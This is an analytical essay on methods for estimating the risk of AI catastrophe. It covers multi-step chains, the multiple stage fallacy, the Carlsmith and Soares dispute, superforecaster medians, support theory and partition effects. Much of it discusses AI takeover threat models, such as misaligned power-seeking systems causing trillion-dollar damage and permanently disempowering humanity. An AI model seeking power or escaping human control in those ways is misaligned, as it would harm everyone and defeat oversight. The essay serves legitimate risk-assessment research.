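The two prompts made the forecasts more extreme. The average distance from 50% rose from 13 percentage points under the plain prompt to about 17 under each of the others. But the average forecast hardly changed, going from 45.3% to 45.6% and 46.0%. If the models had been multiplying the probabilities of many steps, each shaded downward, the average should have fallen noticeably. Most of the questions were about topics like share prices and the weather, which don't naturally divide into long chains of steps, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect on catastrophe questions.

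A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts with an initial probability and updates it with each piece of evidence, worsened the Brier score by 0.030. Only one other prompt had a statistically significant effect, and it also reduced accuracy.

### Combining the parts by formula

A formula doesn't have to make forecasts worse. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model first calculates a base probability, often from market data. The model then lists recent developments that the calculation leaves out and gives each a multiplier for the odds. For example, a base probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multipliers of 2 and 0.8 change the odds to 0.4, or a probability of about 29%.

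With GPT-5.4, this system improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, compared with an agent that searched the web and then gave a probability. Much of the gain could come from the market calculations. To test the formula's effect, Cao and colleagues had the model combine its factors in prose instead, which worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082. That test covered only 37 events, too few to establish whether the formula helps.

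These multipliers can be above or below 1, so an exaggerated reason to expect the event can offset an exaggerated reason to doubt it. But the probability of a step in a chain cannot exceed 100%, so each added step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

The two methods share some problems. When Cao and colleagues removed the check that stops the model from counting related developments as separate factors, the score worsened to 0.082. On stock-price questions, another model reviewed the multipliers after the outcome was known and found many more exaggerated effects than understated ones, so careful record-keeping made the errors easier to find but didn't prevent them.

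The relevant test for catastrophe estimates is to have the same assessors estimate an event both directly and as a product of conditional steps, then score both answers. None of these experiments included that test. The improvement that Bosse and colleagues found is evidence for researching subquestions before answering, but not evidence that multiplying the answers to those subquestions would have produced a better forecast.

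### How differences grew in the cyber-risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows how modest differences in component estimates can compound. Each of its nine models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the modellers compared estimates from human experts with estimates from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five personas.

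The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. The experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the model's did, and the two increases could differ by more than a factor of ten.

If the model's estimates for six steps were each 6% lower than the experts', its probability of a successful attack would be 31% lower, which is far less than a tenfold difference. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the product of those three would be 37 times smaller. Splitting only the probability of success into more steps would therefore refine the part on which the panels already agreed most closely. Nobody knows which panel's estimates are closer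 to the truth.

In another scenario, espionage by the most capable state hackers, the models' estimates implied, strangely, that access to the best AI of the time would *reduce* the expected damage. Sonnet lowered all four main factors, and its explanations included the idea that AI tools might mislead the hackers or slow them down. Small changes in the same direction compound when the factors are multiplied, so if each of the four falls by 10%, the product falls by 34%.

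That result is hard to believe, because such a capable group could stop using a tool that was getting in its way. Sonnet acknowledged in its explanations that the hackers could probably limit the disruption. The modellers found a second cause. Sonnet sometimes replaced a wide, lopsided uncertainty range in the original figures with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowered the average even when its best guess had barely changed.

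As a shortcut, the modellers didn't ask for new estimates of any step whose probability without AI was already at least 85%. This happened to prevent assessors from shading those steps down, but it also prevented them from raising the estimates. If three steps stay at 85% when AI would raise each to 99%, their product is 37% too low.

### What the steps make visible

Splitting an event into conditional steps can reveal disagreements that don't show up in direct estimates, even if the product of the steps' probabilities is inaccurate. Suppose two assessors both give a catastrophe a 3% chance. The first thinks the necessary technology has a 30% chance of arriving and would then have a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. The second gives 5% and 60%. If new evidence raised the chance of the technology arriving to 90% for both, the first assessor should move to 9% and the second to 54%.

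Splitting an event into steps also makes it clearer which parts of the estimate to update when new evidence arrives. The cyber-risk models link most factors to scores on one of two sets of security tasks. They use BountyBench, which contains real software vulnerabilities, for factors that involve exploiting a system, and Cybench, a set of competition problems, for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. When a new AI system solves harder tasks, the modellers can update the relevant factors and recalculate the total. Some of the links are weak because neither set tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to some of the attacks.

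A reviewer can check individual steps too. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly replaced with false values and false supporting explanations. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test with only one reviewer, and the false values would have been easier to spot if they were far from the real ones. Still, such errors would be much harder to find in a single overall probability.

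The steps can also show which change matters most. When the steps are multiplied together, doubling one from 20% to 40% doubles the total, while raising another from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth. On a logarithmic scale, the first change accounts for about 85% of the combined increase. When the modellers applied this method to their nine scenarios, they found that none of the four main factors was the largest source of added risk in all nine, which a direct estimate of the total damage could not have revealed.

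These benefits don't keep growing with the number of steps. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate very narrow steps may each imagine a different way to carry them out, so that the combined numbers describe no possible attack. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly worried that fine detail could give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than letting experts consider every route at once, usually when records show how often attackers succeed at the step but not how they do it. An estimate based on those records already includes routes that nobody thought to list.

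## The dispute over multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He reached this figure by multiplying the conditional probabilities of six steps. A dozen reviewers gave their own probabilities for his argument. Some critics thought his numbers were wrong. Others thought the method had lowered his estimate, and that listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive would have raised it.

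### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capability (they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion), agentic *planning* (they make and carry out plans) and *strategic* awareness (they understand what gaining power over people would achieve). He calls such a system "practically PS-aligned" if it does not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets once deployed.

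His premises, close to his own wording, are that by 2070:

1. "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" (65%).
2. "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" (80%).
3. It will be "much harder" to develop practically PS-aligned systems than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
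5. Some of this power-seeking will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. "This will constitute an existential catastrophe", meaning a drastic loss of value from the futures humanity could realistically reach (95%).

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 5.1\%$$

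Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also warned that his estimate was unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but a change to the fifth premise alone could account for it, since raising that premise from 40% to 80% gives 10.3%.

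The wording of the second premise varies slightly within Carlsmith's report. The opening summary refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, while the version given with the 80% estimate mentions only building them. Carlsmith presumably meant the same thing both times, but an incentive to do both is a narrower condition, and a panel of AI assessors would see only the version its organiser gave it.

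### The multiple stage fallacy

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. One of his examples was an article in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six "stages of doom". Trump won the nomination.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's list of errors in multi-stage estimates, which includes those described in the previous section: people fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, overlook alternative routes and give every stage a middling probability. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule about conditioning isn't enough, because someone who only imagines Trump winning the first four stages will change their mind less than someone who watches him do it. He also thinks motivated sceptics will be tempted to list more stages.

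Carlsmith had warned readers about all three errors. He pointed out that using very few premises, or none, can also mislead, because it hides how many things an event requires. As a partial check, he gave a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%.

This is some evidence that the number of steps did not produce his answer. His six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61%, and if he had given every step 61% regardless of its content, three steps would have come to 23%. But he had tried to make the versions consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The three-premise event doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage, so it should be at least as probable as the six-premise event. His probability for it is half a percentage point lower, though that could easily be due to rounding.

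Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, still suspected that the 5% was mostly a product of the method. He argued that someone trying to look "reasonably uncertain" will drift towards 50% on each step. Assigning exactly 50% to each step gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and he found it striking that 5% was close to their geometric mean. This is weak evidence for his suspicion, because Carlsmith's probabilities ranged from 40% to 95% and his two versions gave nearly the same total.

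Soares then tried both versions on himself. With three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either.

Soares was probably right. For him the two events were practically the same, since he was certain of the incentives, and AI systems could hardly disempower all of humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage. The narrower event should have been about as probable as the broader one, so splitting the event more finely seems to have lowered his estimate by about 8 points. That effect is small compared with the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%.

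### Soares's objections to the individual premises

Most of that gap comes from ordinary disagreements about AI. On the first premise, Soares argued that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. He also argued that experts could no longer name specific obstacles, as they could before machines mastered Go and image recognition. Carlsmith replied that neuroscience has also made fifty years of progress and may still be less than halfway to emulating a brain.

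Carlsmith had doubts about the second premise because collections of specialised systems, none of them an APS system, might be able to do most of the work people want from AI. Soares rounded the premise's probability up to 100%.

They were much further apart on the third premise, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and Soares 90%. Soares expected alignment to take longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he didn't expect it to be extraordinarily hard. He also thought competition would push people to deploy the systems even if they didn't look very safe. Carlsmith expected developers to spend years working with such systems and learning from their failures before the stakes became so high.

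Their disagreement about the fourth and fifth premises was partly about warning shots, serious accidents that people survive and learn from. Carlsmith saw a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of everyone. Soares thought few AI systems would be capable enough to cause the first but not the second. He also doubted that governments would learn from a warning, because the coronavirus had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet he saw no prospect of a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but mentioned the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He was already considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, to reflect its link with the fourth.

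The two men differed mainly over how hard alignment is and whether humanity could recover from a failure. On a logarithmic scale, these two premises, the third and fifth, account for about 64% of the gap between the products of 5% and 77%. Comparing the products without the steps would not have revealed this.

Soares also argued more generally that if the future follows the first few stages someone named in advance, that person probably understands something, so the later stages deserve more confidence too. Similarly, a successful first step at a hospital made weak defences more likely.

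Carlsmith accepted the argument but wasn't sure how far it applied. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious causal connection to when powerful AI arrives. He thought the best candidate for a link was that the same people, such as Yudkowsky, might turn out to be right about both.

### Listing what must go right

If survival requires A, B and C, then catastrophe follows if any one of them fails. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires every condition to hold, and Soares as its example of a disjunctive model, in which any one failure is enough. It calls both models simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

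Soares illustrated the second approach with three things that humanity might need to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These weren't his own estimates; he wanted to show that cautious answers can make catastrophe look likely as easily as unlikely.

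Carlsmith's report did include versions about avoiding catastrophe, but unlike lists of this kind, they treated the negation of any one of his premises as enough for safety. His 5% estimate of catastrophe therefore became a 95% estimate of safety. Soares objected that this kept the same structure, because catastrophe still required every item on the list while safety required only one.

Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 20% chance otherwise, its overall probability is 22.5% + (77.5% × 20%), or 38%. Requiring all three conditions for survival is the same mistake as treating an optional step as necessary, except that here it raises the estimate of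 catastrophe.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90% and gave a much longer list of conditions for avoiding it. A workable plan for using advanced AI to prevent disaster must exist, and a leading organisation must know the plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers must spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an advanced system to study. The organisation must also tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology.

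He anticipated the objection that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse, and conceded that the conditions are correlated. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and however many problems he lists, it can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's general competence. He answered that he had little hope of being wrong about that. This defence is reasonable, but it means that his estimate depends mainly on his judgment of human competence, and that the long list of problems supports it much less than it seems to.

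The list also omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. titotal, whose criticism of the expert panel on AI came up earlier, objected in a comment that Soares had treated this as nearly certain without stating it. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the assumption, arguing that human intelligence is far below what is possible and that AI took about a year to go from first beating a professional Go player to being unbeatable by professionals. If the true probability of defeat is well below 100%, a failure of alignment would not be enough for ruin, and the estimate would have to come down.

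### Does safe behaviour have to generalise many times over?

A recent discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, applied the fallacy to one of the central arguments for pessimism. Developers can correct an AI system while it is weaker than people, but may not be able to once it is stronger. Pessimists argue that if two dozen things change between those two situations, some safety measure is bound to fail, and nobody gets a second attempt.

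The sceptic in the discussion asked why this wasn't the multiple stage fallacy. If safe behaviour has a 90% chance of carrying over, splitting it into 24 requirements and giving each a 95% chance produces an estimate of only 29%. Each requirement would need about 99.6% to produce an estimate of 90%, and few people would feel comfortable writing down a number that high. The sceptic compared this with arguing that no image generator could ever work because it would have to learn hands, birds and pleasing compositions separately. Image generators do work, and the skills they need were evidently not independent.

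Another participant replied that developers did not get image generators right on the first attempt either. Early versions produced bizarre pictures, and developers could keep improving the generators because a bad picture harms nobody. This answers the example well, but it doesn't show that the 24 requirements are independent.

The probability given to the next requirement should depend on what happened with the earlier ones, and a list of separate 95% figures leaves out that dependence. If a team has repeatedly noticed problems only after they happened, people should expect it to miss the next one too. There is more reason for hope if the team has kept preventing problems.

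### Is multiplication a fallacy?

The chain rule is a theorem, so if a multi-step estimate is wrong, one or more of the conditional probabilities must be wrong, or some steps must be unnecessary. A participant in the LessWrong discussion joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. A critic who calls an estimate an example of the multiple stage fallacy therefore still has to name the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it.

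Kaufman made this defense after Yudkowsky used one of his estimates as an "egregious" example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him. He replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and said so in a footnote. He saw only one realistic route to revival, scanning and simulating the brain, and gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had set the probability at which he would sign up. But he admitted that it is hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb them, and that his categories for "other" problems had added up to a 75% chance of failure in an earlier version.

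He also pointed out that businesses successfully use this method to estimate how many website visitors will complete each stage of a purchase. This shows that multiplying steps can work, but a business can count how many people reached each stage last month, whereas there is no record of how often misaligned AI systems disempower humanity after causing a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith argued that some events need many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody would object to multiplying those probabilities. The skill lies in choosing steps that match the real structure of the event. An underlying factor that makes several steps more likely, such as Trump being a much better campaigner than people thought, should be its own step. Carlsmith regarded three premises as close to the minimum for his own argument: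 powerful AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubted that catastrophes outside his six premises made up more than half of the total risk.

The premise about incentives is easy to misstate. One critic on LessWrong complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even *try* to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the premise requires strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower category than agentic AI, and the critic accepted the correction.

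The correction didn't settle whether 80% was too low. A third participant offered to bet on the premise, arguing that more than $1 billion of spending a year should count as a strong incentive and that companies were plainly trying to build such systems already. The person who had made the correction would have given 90% or perhaps 95%, but no higher, because some other kind of AI might be more competitive by the time anyone can build an APS system. That person also agreed that Carlsmith's estimate was an example of the fallacy, because AI could take over even without strong incentives. Changing the 80% to 95% would only raise the product from 5.1% to 6.1%.

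### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

The dozen reviewers, including Soares, gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to above 77%, with a median of about 3%. On their form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, they gave rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims", so some may have been estimating different events. One gave far less than a 0.1% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe *if it happened*, which looks more like an unconditional estimate of the catastrophe.

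These reviews are a weak test of the method. Nine reviewers gave a definite number for every premise, and eight of them gave an overall estimate within a point of the product, probably because they just multiplied. The ninth reviewer's premises multiply to 44%, but that reviewer's overall estimate was 65%. The two figures are incoherent if they are for the same event, but they may be consistent if the 65% also covers other routes to catastrophe.

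The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. They answered individually, discussed the questions as a team and could update their answers until May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
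| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. But their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then cope with them. The sixth premise is largely an ethical question about the value of a future under AI control, so part of the difference isn't about forecasting.

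The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for each premise. The fallacy would produce this kind of gap, but the gap doesn't show that any superforecaster committed it. The median for each premise may come from a different person, and the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products, even if everyone's estimates are coherent. The gap also doesn't show that 1% is more accurate than 0.2%.

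Only comparing each person's own estimates can reveal incoherence. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their products differed from the probability they would have given directly. But someone who has just multiplied six numbers already knows the product, and may adjust the direct answer to fit it. It would be cleaner to get the two estimates from separate groups, or to ask for the direct estimate first. With AI assessors, starting a new conversation for each version would be enough.

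Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters questions outside the six premises. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product, 2.4%, is higher than the 1%, but the later deadline could explain the difference. They also gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, twice their estimate for AGI. Both estimates could be right because the definitions differ, but the 40-point gap is surprising given how demanding Carlsmith's definition of an APS system is.

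### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used a longer chain of steps to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. It was entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include large-scale deployment.

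| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
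| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to get 0.4%, and acknowledged that doing so is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would need a geometric mean of 79% to reach 10%, and theirs is 58%. They wrote that their answer was much lower than their intuition, so they too had a gap between direct and multi-step estimates. They trusted the multi-step estimate because they believed they had not missed any parallel routes and had conditioned each step on the earlier ones.

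They conditioned their estimates more carefully than a critic might assume. They expected chip factories and power plants to be built far faster in a world on its way to AGI than in the world as a whole. They also thought progress towards AGI would make wars and strict regulation more likely, so conditioning on earlier success can make a later step less probable.

The step about robots is necessary only because the definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, which includes physical work. An AI system confined to computers might still do most scientific research or cause a catastrophe. The contest also welcomed essays about related ideas such as transformative AI. Someone who cared mainly about danger could reasonably drop the step, which would raise the product from 0.4% to 0.7%.

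AI may also not need to learn faster than humans. The contest asked for AI that people can train quickly. But if the question were only whether AI performs the work, a slow learner might be good enough, because a system that takes ten years to learn a job could then run as a million copies.

The step with the lowest probability, 16%, concerns the cost of running AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate of the human brain's computation, allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude either way, and compared this with likely hardware progress. But the step assumes that someone has already invented the algorithms. Researchers would struggle to develop algorithms that need a billion times more computing power than they can afford, because they couldn't train or test them. Success at the first two steps is therefore evidence that AGI is not enormously expensive to run, and the 16%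 estimate may not fully reflect this.

The same unknown affects the production of chips and power. They judge that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If AGI can run for $25 an hour, the smaller number becomes more likely, and so does the investment needed to produce that many wafers.

The last five steps could count the same obstacles twice. If companies have already built the robots and multiplied the world's chip production, no war has prevented them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noticed this, and wrote in a footnote that it might make more sense to estimate chip production assuming nothing derails it. Multiplying the steps is valid if they estimated the 46% that way, but if the 46% already allowed for wars and depressions, the last five steps count them twice. Removing all five would raise the total to 1.1%, so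 double counting alone can't explain the low estimate.

Progress since 2023 affects only some of the steps. AI agents now research questions on the web and trade on prediction markets, as in some of the experiments described earlier, which should raise the probability of the first step. Current models are also cheap to run: Kauk's bill for 3,330 calls was $35. But no model can yet do nearly all human work, so their price doesn't establish what a human-equivalent hour will cost. Current models also provide little direct evidence about robots or chip factory construction.

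Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that changing one step at a time makes little difference. Raising the cost step from 16% to 40% brings the total only to 1.0%. But if AI turns out to be easier than they thought, several steps should change together. If the first five become 90%, 80%, 40%, 80% and 80%, the total is about 7%, 17 times the original estimate but still below the range of the contest judges' estimates. The judges may have had a less demanding event in mind, or been too optimistic about the technology.

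One critic on LessWrong thought that anyone who multiplies six or more stages and gets a tiny number has at least a 90% chance of having severely underestimated the odds. The critic reasoned that a good forecaster might have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, which leaves only an 8% chance of getting the whole model right. The critic may have been joking, since this argument against multiplying six probabilities does so itself.

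### What a fixed AI panel would inherit

An organiser who fixes the models, template and pooling rule in advance can still choose whether to list conditions for catastrophe or for survival. An extreme panel might answer 61%, the geometric mean of Carlsmith's probabilities, to every step. Multiplying its answers for six conditions gives a catastrophe risk of about 5% if the conditions are for catastrophe, but about 95% if they are for survival, because the 5% is then the chance of survival. The panel answers the same way in both cases, and either list could look reasonable to a reader who saw only that one.

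Real assessors would presumably pay more attention to the steps than this, so their two estimates would be closer. But if they rated likely steps even slightly too low, that would still push the two estimates in opposite directions. Whoever chooses the list may therefore be choosing the direction of the error, even without meaning to. Someone who has worked on AI safety for years may naturally list everything that has to go right, while a sceptic lists what would have to happen for the danger to be real.

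Testing this requires a second list to compare with Carlsmith's six premises, written from scratch and made up of conditions that must all hold for safety. The same assessors must answer both lists in separate conversations, along with a direct question about the same event. Asking them for the negation of each of Carlsmith's premises would not work, because catastrophe would still need all six premises. It would show whether the assessors answer consistently when a question changes from "will" to "won't".

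No published study appears to have asked a single panel, whether of people or AI models, to estimate the risk using both a list of steps to catastrophe and a list of steps to survival. Soares came closest when he set a list for survival beside Carlsmith's list for catastrophe, but he made up the probabilities for the survival list to illustrate his argument. The effect of the choice of list on a panel's estimate is therefore unknown.

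## Listing the ways an event could happen

Question writers can also divide an event into alternatives, any one of which is enough to cause it. A hospital's files might end up encrypted because an employee opened a malicious email, someone stole a password, or the hospital ran outdated software. Organisers add the probabilities of alternatives, rather than multiplying them as they do for a chain of steps.

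Suppose the chances of the three routes for the coming year are 6%, 3% and 5%. Their sum, 14%, is right if no hospital falls victim by two routes in the same year. If the routes are independent and can overlap, the correct figure is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 13.4%. The overlap is small here because the probabilities are small. Adding larger probabilities can give an impossible total. For example, Soares's three illustrative conditions for survival, at 50%, 75% and 60%, imply chances of failure that add up to 115%.

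An author can use a list of alternatives in several ways:

- unpack the event, by putting the list into its description and still asking for one number, as in "human extinction caused by AI, through an engineered pandemic, a war or any other route";
- ask about each route separately and add the answers;
- present a partition, a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and have the assessor divide 100% among them.

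A coherent assessor would give the event the same total each time, provided that the routes don't overlap and the list includes them all.

### Support theory

People's totals often do change. To explain this, Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person can call to mind. The judged probability of a description H, as opposed to its rival A, is

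$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where $s$ stands for support. If "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "it doesn't" has a support of 8, the judged probability is 20%. Unpacking the first description might raise its support to 4, and the judgment would rise to 33%. Unpacking the second might raise its support from 8 to 12 and lower the judgment to 14%.

According to Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, a list adds support because it can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and because it draws attention to those they already knew about.

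In a test of the theory, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

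Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students, and asked half of them how likely the patient was to survive his stay in hospital and the other half how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever a question asks about, the answers should have added up to more than 100%. Support theory predicts the observed total, because both groups compared the same two descriptions. With four outcomes, each physician compared one named outcome with an unspecified "anything else", which had less support than the three outcomes it contained would have had if they had been named.

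Two experiments count against another explanation, that people take being asked about an outcome as a hint that it's worth considering. The physicians knew that their colleagues were evaluating other outcomes. Tversky and Koehler also had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The percentages still added up to more than 100%, even though a random digit can't be a hint.

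### What people miss when the list is short

Engineers use fault trees to organise everything that could go wrong with a system. The tree starts with the failure and branches into categories of causes, usually with a last branch for "all other problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, varied the branches of a tree for a car that fails to start. In one comparison, people imagined 100 such cars and divided them among the branches. Some saw a tree with several major branches missing.

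If a fault tree omits branches that would have accounted for 30 cars, and "all other problems" would have accounted for 10, then "all other problems" should now get 40. *Fault Trees* found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. Splitting one branch into two also made that kind of fault seem more important, while adding detail to branches had little effect.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to "all other". They may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure what "all other" covers, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The last explanation is a particular concern for a panel of AI assessors, because the question text may be their only information about what the organisers consider relevant.

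Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect in diagnosis. They told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University about a 22-year-old actress with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

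A list can affect judgments even when it is only part of the background. In another of their experiments, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. One version of the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and the other also named four more serious conditions. The share who recommended a brain scan was 20% with the short version and 32% with the long one. The number of dangers named as examples in the background section of a question about AI could affect estimates in the same way.

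### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates in a contest might reasonably give each a 10% chance. But if they divide the outcomes into "A wins" and "A doesn't win", equal shares would give A 50%. People's estimates tend to drift towards equal shares among whatever outcomes they have in mind, a tendency psychologists call partition dependence.

Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that a paraphrase alone can cause this. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, yes and no. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven. The event is the same, apart from ties. Their first experiment used three such pairs of questions. When the wording suggested many outcomes, 49% of answers matched the equal share among them, compared with 19% when it suggested only two.

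Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans.

| Question | Equal shares, two outcomes / several | Average answer, two outcomes / several |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% |
| Weather event covering five of the seven days | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% |
| Job offer for one of ten candidates | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% |

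In all three rows the average moved in the same direction as the equal share, including the second, where more outcomes meant a higher answer. Most effects were smaller than in the original experiments. There was no clear effect on a question about one of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones stock index, or on people's choice between a safe reward and a gamble. In 2003, 23% took the gamble when its description suggested two outcomes and 11% when it suggested more, but in the replication the figures were 21% and 24%.

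The effect occurs even when people have some relevant knowledge. Those who answered the question about the job offer had read part of the candidate's recommendation letter. Ding and Feldman note that later work by Fox and Clemen, among others, explored how the effect depends on expertise and confidence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect also occurs when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single estimate.

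The pull may also explain much of the diagnosis result. The long list had six lines, so equal shares would put 17% on gastroenteritis and 67% on the four lines that replaced "none of the above". The doctors' averages were close to those shares, at 16% and 69%. Redelmeier and colleagues offer a different explanation, suggesting that the list reminded the doctors of overlooked diseases or made familiar ones more prominent.

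### An illustration with a considered 10%

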